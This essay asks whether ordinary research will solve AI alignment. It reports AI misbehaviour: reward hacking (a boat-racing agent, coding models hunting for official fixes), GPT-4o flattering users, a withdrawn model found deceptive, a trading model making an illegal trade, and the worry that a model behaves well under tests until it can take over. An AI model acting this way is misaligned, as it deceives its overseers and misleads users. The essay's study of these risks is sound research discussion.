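# Whether ordinary scientific practice will eventually solve the alignment problem

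## What would it mean for ordinary science to solve alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than the people who check it. Researchers define the problem differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that current work leans towards behaviour, and that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent to this one. Some people expect ordinary scientific practice to solve alignment eventually, as it has solved many other hard problems. Others think that somebody has to organise an effort specifically to solve it.

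The difficulty begins with training. To make a chat assistant, a company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Nobody knows how to write "be a good assistant" as a formula, so developers use the score as a proxy. Training then strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers intended it.

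OpenAI ran into this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score, and that users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, all of which OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage. Before launch, the company's tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a few expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and the user trial, completed the release on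 25 April and began a full withdrawal on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a purer case of the same fault, in a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

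Researchers now call this reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines as getting a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation without doing the intended task. It has persisted through a decade of better models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen software problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for them, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak. If so, developers could do a lot to reduce reward hacking by fixing those environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that the behaviour comes from optimising any proxy objective with a capable model and not from particular training choices. Its evidence is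 that models game simple test environments without being trained on them. But these models had already been through their developers' training, so the result doesn't rule out Gui's explanation.

### Ordinary practice and dedicated effort

Suppose a university researcher wants to know why chatbots flatter users. She picks the topic herself, probably one close to her earlier work that could produce a result before a grant runs out. She writes a proposal, and a panel of scientists ranks it against others. If she gets the grant, she does the work and submits a paper to a journal or conference, where a few peers judge whether it is sound, new and interesting enough to publish. Other researchers then cite the paper or ignore it. Hiring committees and the next grant panel look at her publications and citations, so these judgements help decide who gets to choose topics next. In a company, a manager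 with a budget replaces the panel, and usefulness to a product counts alongside publication or instead of it.

In ordinary scientific practice, researchers and funders choose the topics, competitive grants or company budgets pay for the work, and the work is judged through peer review, publication and citation. Nobody has the job of making sure that a particular problem gets solved. A field covers its important problems only if enough people, each following their own judgement and interests, happen to spread out across them.

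A dedicated effort commits people, money and an organisation to solving one named problem, whether or not the work is publishable or profitable. In NASA's Apollo programme, for example, managers could identify what a moon landing still required and fund it, even if the work was dull. A single company can contain both a dedicated effort and ordinary practice, since it may have one team working on alignment for its own sake and another fixing product faults that have recently caused embarrassment.

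People disagree about how much the extra commitment helps. One commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that alignment needs very focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. But the commenter also describes science as a graph in which each result depends on earlier ones, and asks how far a specialised organisation could get with the results available today. If the missing results have to come from general research in computer science or mathematics, a dedicated team may spend its first years waiting for them.

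### Four grades of solution

People who argue about whether science will "solve alignment" often have different finishing lines in mind. It helps to keep four of them apart, and the flattering chatbot can serve as the example for each:

- Present models behave as intended. OpenAI removes the flattery, and people who read the answers can confirm that it has gone.
- The methods keep working when the system outperforms its checkers. The assistant gives advice on drug design that nobody on the staff can evaluate, and its developers can still tell honest advice from advice that merely pleases.
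- There is a guarantee for any system. Somebody can prove, and not only test, that a system of whatever design and ability will do what its developers intend.
- People have settled which values a system should serve. The user wants comfort, the company wants him to come back tomorrow, his doctor wants him to hear the truth, and there is an agreed answer about whose wishes the assistant should follow.

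The evidence from current models is mixed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned". His colleague Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent turns against the organisation it works for, fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That is a real gain on one family of tests, but it doesn't guarantee that new models will be aligned. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026), OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways.

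Hubinger and Leike both reserve their worry for systems that outperform whoever checks them. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what a model produces. They rely on this when they write training data, read transcripts and measure progress. Once they can't follow a model's actions, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. The GPT-4o episode shows how much depends on people understanding the output. OpenAI fixed the mistake within days because people could see that the answers were bad.

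Scalable oversight is a family of methods that aims to extend human checking, for example by using weaker but trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, says in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article by the AI news outlet Transformer, that the basic versions have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

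A guarantee is a still higher standard. Casper and Mindermann use two terms from systems engineering that distinguish the last two grades. Verification means checking whether the developers built the system right, that is, whether it meets its specification. It can yield anything from a qualitative argument to a guarantee. Validation means checking whether they built the right system, that is, whether the specification and the finished product meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. A mathematician might one day supply a guarantee, unless impossibility results in computer science rule it out. It is hard to see what experiment would settle whose needs come first when they conflict. That question seems to belong to ethics and politics, and it could remain open even if a laboratory succeeded at everything else on the list.

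Here, a complete solution to alignment means a set of methods that can be shown to keep AI systems aligned at every level of capability that anyone will build. The methods must work even on systems that outperform the people or tools checking them, and there must be good evidence that they do. A complete solution doesn't require a proof covering every conceivable machine, or an end to moral disagreement.

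### What a less than complete solution could still do

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith deliberately sets the bar lower than a complete solution. He starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither users nor designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet and leave humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, where "superintelligent" means vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task. By Carlsmith's definition, people have solved the problem when they have achieved both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

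People can also avert failure in other ways. They "avoid" the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They "handle" it if they build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for a narrow range of work, such as mathematical research, or under very tight confinement. In either case, people might still get the benefits by other means, such as AI with a narrower range of abilities, agents with only short-term goals, or enhanced human minds. He calls safety without the benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary.

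Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem leaves out several stricter standards. It doesn't require that anyone be able to safely build the most powerful agents possible, or keep pace with reckless competitors while staying safe. It doesn't require ruling out a loss of control forever, or even for the next few decades. It also doesn't require "complete alignment", in which the AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. He stops short of these standards because a partial solution would provide help with what remains. Safe superintelligent systems could work on the next generation of systems, or report that they can't find a way to make it safe. If they tried their hardest and failed, he argues, people working alone would not have done better. He thinks that AI somewhat below superintelligence might already be enough to change the situation radically.

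If he is right, human researchers only have to get far enough that AI systems can be trusted to carry on the work, which demands much less of ordinary science than a complete solution. But people still have to judge the AI systems' work. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, such as the AI and the way its makers built it. When people can't follow the research, they have to rely on what they know about the process. They then need to know that a system more capable than they are is honestly trying to help, which is most of what they were missing in the first place. So relying on AI help still seems to require solving the problem of outperformed checkers, though perhaps for less capable systems.

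### Four parts of the claim

The claim that ordinary science will solve alignment is different from other claims that sound similar. *Senses of alignment by default*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the view that misalignment is possible, but ordinary commercial incentives are strong enough to keep dangerously misaligned systems off the market. A person can believe that without expecting a scientific solution. The claim about science requires four things to be true, and different evidence bears on each.

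Ordinary science can solve alignment only if a solution exists, and even people who know the systems well disagree about whether one does. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the alignment of superhuman systems as a solvable problem in machine learning. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said one December that safe, aligned AI was possible but would not come without regulation. According to a later headline in The Information, he said that aligning AI with human goals might be impossible. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Axios, describes a similar split inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where some researchers expect to fix the technical problems eventually and others want their employers to permanently stop training ever more intelligent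 models. The answer also depends on what counts as a solution, since methods that work on every system anyone builds could exist even if a universal guarantee does not.

For ordinary science to solve alignment, researchers have to work on it, including the hard part. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, since he thought current strategies would be enough. He may be right, but if he is wrong, success with present models will have led a capable person to stop working on the problem of stronger ones. In the same article, Greenblatt says that people have put less effort into scalable oversight than he had hoped, and that the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

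For ordinary science to solve alignment, its institutions have to recognise a solution when someone finds it. In many fields success is easy to see, because the bridge stands or the patient recovers. OpenAI's review of GPT-4o is a small example of the opposite, since the measurements favoured the wrong decision and the informative evidence was a few testers' unease. Although that was a company's launch review, journal referees of alignment research also depend on measurements. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes certain results harder to believe. *AI risk intro 2 solving the problem* adds that the field has no consensus on how to tackle the problem or on which parts of it matter most. Without that consensus, reviewers can still spot careless work, but they will find it harder to judge whether careful work has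 solved anything.

The solution also has to arrive before people need it. Suppose a town sits below a cracked dam that will hold for twenty years, and its engineers will find a sound repair in thirty. The engineers will eventually solve the problem, but the town will flood first. If S is the date a working solution is ready and N is the date people first need it, solving alignment "eventually" requires only that there be some date S, whereas solving it "in time" requires S to come before N.

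The two claims can therefore deserve very different confidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a solution exists, a 90 percent chance that researchers with unlimited time would find it if it exists, and a 90 percent chance that their institutions would recognise it once found. Multiplying these gives about 73 percent for "eventually". If the same person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such a solution would come soon enough, "in time" gets about 36 percent. The figures are invented, and in practice the probabilities depend on one another, since more people working on the problem would bring S forward and make it more likely that S comes at all.

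In many fields, a product can't be sold until the problem is solved, so N can't come before S. An airline, for example, can't sell seats on an aeroplane that won't fly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *AI risk intro 2 solving the problem*, expects AI to be different. He argues that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without having solved alignment, so reality won't "force" anyone to solve it until too late. But N also depends on what developers decide to build and release, and on how fast the technology moves. A company that withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, may delay N a little without bringing S any closer.

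## Why do some researchers expect ordinary research to be enough?

Christiano worries about what companies can sell before alignment is solved, yet he is one of the field's relative optimists. In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, interviewed him and three other optimists: Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, then doctoral students at Berkeley, and the economist Robin Hanson. Shah later summarised the conversations in his newsletter on alignment research, and described all four people as optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". The conversations covered very different ground, but he found three points of agreement. None of the four was much convinced by the traditional arguments for catastrophe, or expected a sudden leap in what AI can do. They thought the problem would become easier once there were powerful systems to study. And they expected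 machine learning researchers to try seriously to fix it as evidence accumulated.

Written out as a chain, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI improves gradually, so there is no single week in which the best system goes from below human level to far above it.
2. Systems too weak to cause a catastrophe therefore come first, and their faults do limited damage where people can see it.
3. Nobody wants a misaligned system, least of all its builders, who would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else.
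4. Researchers therefore find the cause of each fault and remove it before they build something much stronger.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has argued that if AI becomes a large industry well before it becomes dangerous, companies will have their own reasons to work on alignment, and people who never worried about extinction will do much of the research. This is in some tension with Christiano's point about products. Companies will work on the faults that customers notice, but they have less reason to work on a fault that doesn't yet cost them sales.

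### Four people and their numbers

In AI Impacts' August 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave a roughly 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention by longtermists (people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future). He called the figure extremely rough. His optimism depended mostly on expecting gradual progress. If AI jumped from below human level to ten thousand times beyond it in a week, he guessed a 70 percent chance of doom, perhaps more, and he trusted that number even less than his others. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that he gave such a jump at most a one in seven chance, since a higher chance would by itself push the total risk above 10 percent.

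Shah had other reasons, which he later said counted for less. He expected stronger systems to be easier to understand because they would come to use human concepts, such as cause, motive and deception. A researcher might then find the part of a network that responds to deception and monitor it. A colleague replied that an honest system would need the concept of deception too, so finding it is little help in predicting what the system will do. Shah accepted this and said he was suggesting why the job might be easier than people feared, not proposing that method.

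According to Shah's summary, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5 percent. He reached this estimate by considering the ways the argument for doom might fail. There may be no problem, a little effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build the dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough to avoid doom. To take invented numbers, if there were three independent escapes, each with an even chance of working, all three would fail only one time in eight. In reality, the escapes are probably not independent. Christiano also thinks that clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or turn out to be impossible, so a lack of progress so far doesn't discourage him much. Shah doubts that alignment is clean enough for this rule to apply.

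Christiano argued partly that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, since otherwise little value would be left, so any particular candidate is initially unlikely to be one of them. Readers of the newsletter objected that this argument is about where value lies, not what is likely to happen. Nearly all the expected value for someone falling from a 90-storey building lies in the worlds where there is a net below, but they will still almost certainly hit the ground. The objection seems right, at least against reading Christiano's 10 percent as a plain probability of disaster. But even on Christiano's own terms, a dedicated effort would halve the loss, which is strange to believe if ordinary research is going to be enough.

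Gleave gave about a 10 percent chance that the problem is as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests. MIRI is a research organisation known for its pessimism, and Gleave had in mind a caricature of its view, in which any design not built on mathematical principles will be unsafe. He expected AI researchers to solve safety problems eventually, and thought they weren't working on them yet because it still seemed premature. He said he would worry less if they started doing so unprompted. He also thought that the field was not focused on the science and engineering of safe, reliable systems, and that this gave outsiders a chance to help.

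Hanson came closest to saying that people should wait. Progress in most fields comes in small steps, and he expected AI to take centuries. He was content for a few people, "say a hundred", to pay attention to the problem, but thought most effort would be wasted until there was a concrete design to work on. The AI boom then reminded him of earlier ones that had achieved little. That boom has since continued for years and produced the systems whose faults researchers now study, so by his own reasoning people should no longer wait.

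### What the 90 percent took for granted

Near the end of the interview, Shah explained the scenario behind his figure. He had imagined that the AI safety field disappears but its past work remains. Conscientious AI researchers also remain, including those who already did similar work without any influence from longtermists, and they notice failures and correct them. The figure is therefore not his estimate of the chance that things go well if nobody works on safety.

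The figure also covers only the risk from AI systems that pursue goals of their own in conflict with people, not every way AI could go badly. Shah confirmed this in the discussion after Bergal, one of the interviewers, posted the conversation. He said he might have answered 80 or 95 percent at another time of day, though probably not 70 or 99.

Humanity can also survive without a solution. When a newsletter reader asked Shah what researchers would do after a serious warning, he said that if everyone knew that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities) carried a substantial risk of destroying the world, he expected them not to build it until safety was solved. In Carlsmith's terms they would be avoiding the problem, possibly for a long time, and that outcome counts towards the 90 percent just as finding a solution does. By "solved"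 Shah meant only that the AI isn't trying to deceive people or work against them. He would leave the safety of systems far beyond human level to AI systems about ten times as intelligent as people.

Other optimists think avoiding catastrophe depends even less on alignment research. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Transformer reports that the lower estimate applies even if there is no further progress on alignment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, and they would rely mainly on familiar safety measures such as monitoring, auditing and resilient institutions. If they are right, the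 alignment problem could remain unsolved indefinitely without a catastrophe.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used "by default" differently. In 2020 he asked what would happen if deep learning simply kept improving and researchers kept using whatever seemed to work, and he gave about a 10 percent chance that the result would be aligned. He and Shah probably disagree, but the gap between his 10 percent and Shah's 90 doesn't measure by how much, because Wentworth was estimating the chance that AI turns out aligned, and Shah the chance that misalignment doesn't kill people, with researchers responding to each failure.

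### Repairs and patches

Shah thought his main disagreement with the pessimists was probably over whether researchers would solve the problems they found or cover them with patches that stop working on stronger systems. His example was fairness. After somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people worse than others, a great deal of research followed. He thought companies were right to keep deploying the systems in the meantime, since the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that the field will work on a problem once it sees one, but not that it will solve it, and Shah himself said in the later discussion that nobody thinks fairness is solved.

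One reader of the newsletter gave an example less favourable to ordinary research, from image generation. Until about 2014 researchers judged an image model mainly by likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes real images. A model that leaves out whole kinds of image scores badly on this measure. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, then produced pictures so convincing that researchers moved to new measures of quality. People took a while to realise that these networks were failing to produce entire classes of image, and by the reader's account the later fixes were mostly hacks that left a large gap in likelihood. Shah replied that people may just have wanted pretty pictures, in which case the trade was sensible. He agreed that machine learning researchers often patch problems, but only where the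 results don't immediately matter, and he asked for a case in which a patch had done real harm.

The reader's first example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. On his reading of the official crash report, the car could not reliably tell a dangerous situation from a safe one, so its developers had programmed it to hold back from evasive action even after it detected an imminent collision. His second example was an algorithm for allocating extra medical care, which had the wrong objective and made worse decisions for many patients. Shah hadn't heard of the second case, and after learning of it he changed his mind about what would make researchers take the risk more seriously. He now thought they would have to believe that AGI was near and see an AI cause harm "deliberately", knowing that people did not want what it was doing.

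That is a real concession. In the original chain, any visible failure could serve as a warning. If only a deliberate one will do, there may be few warnings, and a system able to do harm on purpose may also be able to hide it. (Some pessimists go further and argue that the first such failure may be the last.)

In a comment on Bergal's post, the colleague who had questioned the deception detector raised a similar doubt. People may notice early on that their systems deceive them, then wrongly believe they have fixed the problem. Suppose developers catch a model lying and train it until their tests detect no more lies. They would get the same test results whether the model had become honest or had learned to lie only in situations the tests don't cover. Shah answered that after a few failures people would at least know to expect deception. His colleague wasn't reassured, since the systems would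 also be getting smarter, and a mistake by just one person in charge of a large team would be enough. Shah pointed to the shareholders, laws, governments and staff that constrain such a person, but agreed that these didn't rule the scenario out.

Nobody wants misaligned AI, but people also want other things. Shah argued in 2019 that racing makes little sense even for selfish developers, since going slightly faster gains them slightly more power but raises the risk that everyone dies, including them. Another reader compared AI companies to energy companies, parts of which have played down the dangers of their product for years. Shah thought the comparison failed because climate change hardly affects the heads of energy companies, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the people who built the AI. His answer depends on developers believing in the danger, and he accepted that people would need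 to roughly agree on the risk. He also said in that discussion that he had become less optimistic about races over the previous week, mostly from talking to AI governance researchers.

### The same argument with real systems to study

In 2019 these arguments were speculation about machines that didn't exist. By the time Wiblin interviewed Shah on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and could argue from current models. His position had changed surprisingly little. He still found no argument showing that catastrophic misalignment was the expected outcome rather than just a plausible one, and he still expected to see many problems in advance. He said researchers could look at what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and deal with it by "fairly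 normal ML research". He thinks AI will speed up this work about as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research.

Shah doubts that training will produce a model that wants to take over the world, because he expects developers using reinforcement learning to reward models for results over a week or a month at most. If they accidentally reward deception, the model would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score within that period. Taking over the world would only help with a goal that extends much further into the future. Shah acknowledges that cheating learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says that no argument rules this out.

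He regards the good behaviour of present models as weak evidence about the later problem, because he worries about systems whose arguments people can't follow and whose reasoning has become alien to them, and current systems aren't like that. At some point AI will become strong enough to take over, and a misaligned system that knows roughly where this point lies could behave well until it gets there. Researchers can only practise before that point, but their methods have to keep working after it. He thinks they can still make progress beforehand on the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing work that is hard to check.

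Adrià Garriga-Alonso takes much more encouragement from current models. In November 2025 Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argued that models are basically coming to do what their developers intend, and that the tools people have now "will probably suffice". He described himself as fairly but not fully convinced. His case rests on observations such as these:

- In a test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. Garriga-Alonso thinks it had guessed, reasonably, that they wanted the trade. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, the rate fell to nearly zero.
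- Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity and then used it to set the model's rewards. Lies fell from 25 percent to 5 percent.
- Models cheat on their training tasks less than he would have expected, and each release seems to reduce it further.
- Models that reason in writing have never been seen planning to take over the world, although they are not yet clever enough to hide such plans.

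From this he concludes that developers can probably use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next.

Readers disputed nearly all of it. Some said that models lie to them daily, inventing quotations and insisting on them when challenged, or claiming that a program works after failing to write it. Others said the models were fumbling rather than lying, like a child who muddles a story. The distinction matters for judging what the models intend, but it matters less to anyone who has to rely on a model's account of its own safety research. The trading result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction worked only after somebody had thought to forbid the behaviour. Developers of a more capable system would have to anticipate what to forbid.

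Garriga-Alonso asks why thoughts of takeover should suddenly appear in models when they never have before. One reply is that if gaining power is useful for most goals, a model may not seek it until it is capable enough to recognise this. Similarly, a weak chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames because it can't tell which endgames are good. Once it can, it will steer towards them, and anyone who understands chess could have predicted this without seeing an example. The reply assumes, however, that the model already has the kind of far-reaching goals that Shah doubts training will produce.

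Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, the two Anthropic researchers, fall somewhere between these positions. Both support the argument about learning from failure. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Hubinger values "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can try out remedies and measure whether they work. This lets researchers practise on faults before they arise on their own, which partly answers the worry about too few warnings. But Leike sums up his view as "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved", and Hubinger's essay replying to Garriga-Alonso calls alignment a hard, unsolved problem.

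Leike, Hubinger and Shah all work on alignment professionally. When Shah says that normal machine learning research can handle the problem, he means research that uses the normal methods: find a fault, form a hypothesis, train, test, try again. He doesn't mean that the work will get done if researchers are left to choose their own topics, and he says that the mere plausibility of catastrophe justifies "a significant amount of effort". One of Garriga-Alonso's critics likewise took the word "default" to include hundreds of very smart people working day and night on the problem.

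There is some evidence that other researchers start working on safety as AI improves. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about safety and ask what had changed their minds. Shah recalls that, with about one exception, they named an advance in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. The optimists of 2019 predicted this, although researchers who are persuaded that safety matters may not go on to work on it.

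Shah's account of his own company also suggests that finding the answer may be only part of the work. He says his team has plenty of ideas and now mostly needs people to implement the obvious ones. Gemini, Google's main model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make it worse on any of the others. Google can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah's team advises on which ones to make, and Google's chief executive can overrule the team if it advises against releasing a model.

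## How long do open problems in mathematics stay open?

Christiano's ten-year rule for clean algorithmic problems is easiest to check in mathematics. A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody has proposed but nobody has proved. We usually know when it was proposed, and mathematicians nearly always agree on when someone has proved or refuted it. Until very recently, they worked on conjectures by ordinary research methods.

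### Measuring the wait

Looking up how long famous problems took to solve underestimates the typical wait, because it leaves out every problem that is still open. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes a 2010 estimate in *New Scientist* that used 18 solved problems to put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50 percent. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) One reader complained that the sample included only solved problems.

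Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a more careful attempt by AI Impacts. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and in 2020 it updated the list. To handle the conjectures that were still open, it used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The method counts a conjecture proposed in 1990 and still open in 2020 as a survivor up to age 30, then leaves it out of the calculation for later ages because its fate after 2020 was unknown.

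A survivorship curve shows the estimated share of conjectures still open at each age. Suppose there are ten conjectures and somebody solves one when it is five years old, so nine-tenths remain open past that age. Three of the other nine are less than 20 years old, so they drop out of the calculation, leaving six. If somebody then solves one of those six at age 20, five-sixths remain open past that point, and the estimated share still open after 20 years is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75 percent. Repeating this step for every age at which a conjecture was solved gives the full curve.

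AI Impacts' curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open at that age and a quarter at age 234. The share resolved after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/117). The table lists this share for four ages, alongside the share implied by the rate that Hisano and Sornette estimated.

| Age of conjecture | Share resolved, Bergal | Share resolved, Hisano and Sornette |
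| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 6% | 10% |
| 20 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 26% | 39% |
| 100 years | 45% | 63% |

If solution times follow an exponential curve, a problem's chance of being solved in the coming year is the same however long it has been open. At AI Impacts' rate, that chance is about 0.6 percent.

These figures cover only conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several ways this may distort the result. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, in which case the forgotten ones would be mostly unsolved and the true half-life would be longer than 117 years. People may also be more likely to remember conjectures solved very recently. Because mathematicians pose more conjectures than they used to, recently solved ones are more likely to be young, which probably also makes the wait look too short. But a conjecture can become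 famous because several generations failed to solve it, while one solved within a year may never get a name. Leaving out the easy ones makes the wait look too long. Hisano and Sornette suspect that their own data are skewed in this way and severely underrepresent conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. Bergal adds that the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

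Hisano and Sornette also started from Wikipedia, so their study is only a partial check on the other. They found dates for 144 conjectures, 60 resolved and 84 open. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, and they built this growth into a simulation. The simplest model that fitted gave each conjecture a 1 percent chance of being resolved each year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69. They didn't put much trust in this model. Curves of other shapes fitted about as well, including one with almost the same half-life but only a 6 percent chance of a solution in the first ten years. The number of mathematicians had also been rising, and their tools had probably been improving, so the rate may not be constant.

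Their forecast for P versus NP, a 41 percent chance of a solution by 2024, shows how easy it is to misuse such a rate. A 1 percent yearly rate gives 41 percent over 53 years, so they appear to have counted from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open in 2012, and at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only about 11 percent. 2024 passed without one. Likewise, the years researchers have already spent on alignment don't count towards the 10 or 20 years in the table.

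Christiano's rule could still be right even though, on either estimate, at most a tenth of conjectures are resolved within ten years. He was talking about algorithmic problems, where the goal is a procedure that does a stated job, and presumably he included the many that are unknown outside the field. If most of those are solved quickly and Wikipedia mainly lists the ones that remain, his rule and AI Impacts' estimate could both be right for the problems they cover. Shah's doubt about the rule applies to both figures. Researchers have no agreed formal statement of alignment that they could set out to prove, so neither the ten-year figure nor the 117-year one can be applied directly to alignment.

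Christiano's rule and both studies also count a negative answer as a resolution. For example, some of Hisano and Sornette's 60 resolved conjectures turned out to be false. A refutation is a perfectly good result for a mathematician, but a proof that no alignment method can work wouldn't give anyone a way to align AI. It would still be a strong reason not to build the system.

### Problems chosen in advance

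A list drawn up in advance avoids some of the distortions of memory, because nobody can later drop a problem for having stayed unsolved. The best-known is the list of 23 problems that David Hilbert published in 1900, and the time they took to solve varied enormously. Max Dehn solved the third, about cutting solids into pieces, almost at once. The tenth, which asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, stayed open until 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The sixth asked for axioms for physics, and people still disagree about what would count as an answer. Even a great mathematician's list included a problem with no clear criterion for a solution, and alignment in its present state looks more like that problem than the third.

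The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, drew up a shorter list in 2000, offering a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. At AI Impacts' rate, each problem had about a 14 percent chance of being solved within 26 years, so the expected number of solutions was about one. Seven problems are far too few to confirm a rate, and Clay chose them partly because they were hard. Still, the result is close to what the earlier rate predicts, and the prize money doesn't seem to have sped up the work.

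Between September and November 2026, two more problems appear to have been solved. If the six problems still open before then had been solved independently at the earlier rate, the chance of two solutions in so short a time would have been less than one in 10,000.

### Has AI made the old rate obsolete?

The first of the two concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the equations allow its speed to grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it found an answer. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It set groups of AI agents, running on an unreleased model, to work on all the open prize problems and some easier related ones. When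 the agents solved one of the easier problems, a version of the Navier–Stokes question for fluids without friction, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches unlimited speed when pushed by a smooth outside force.

OpenAI's staff picked the target, dropped less promising ones and spent several million dollars on computing, by one staff member's estimate. That is much closer to a dedicated effort than to ordinary practice, but the agents built on an idea that ordinary practice had produced. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the strategy to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were using computer simulations and then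 bounding the errors. Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that used no computers in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and he and Córdoba then built solutions out of infinitely many layers that together blow up. Their outside force was too rough to meet Clay's conditions, so the remaining step, which OpenAI's agents completed, was to smooth it. A manager assigning people to the problem in 2020 would probably have put them on the dominant simulation method instead.

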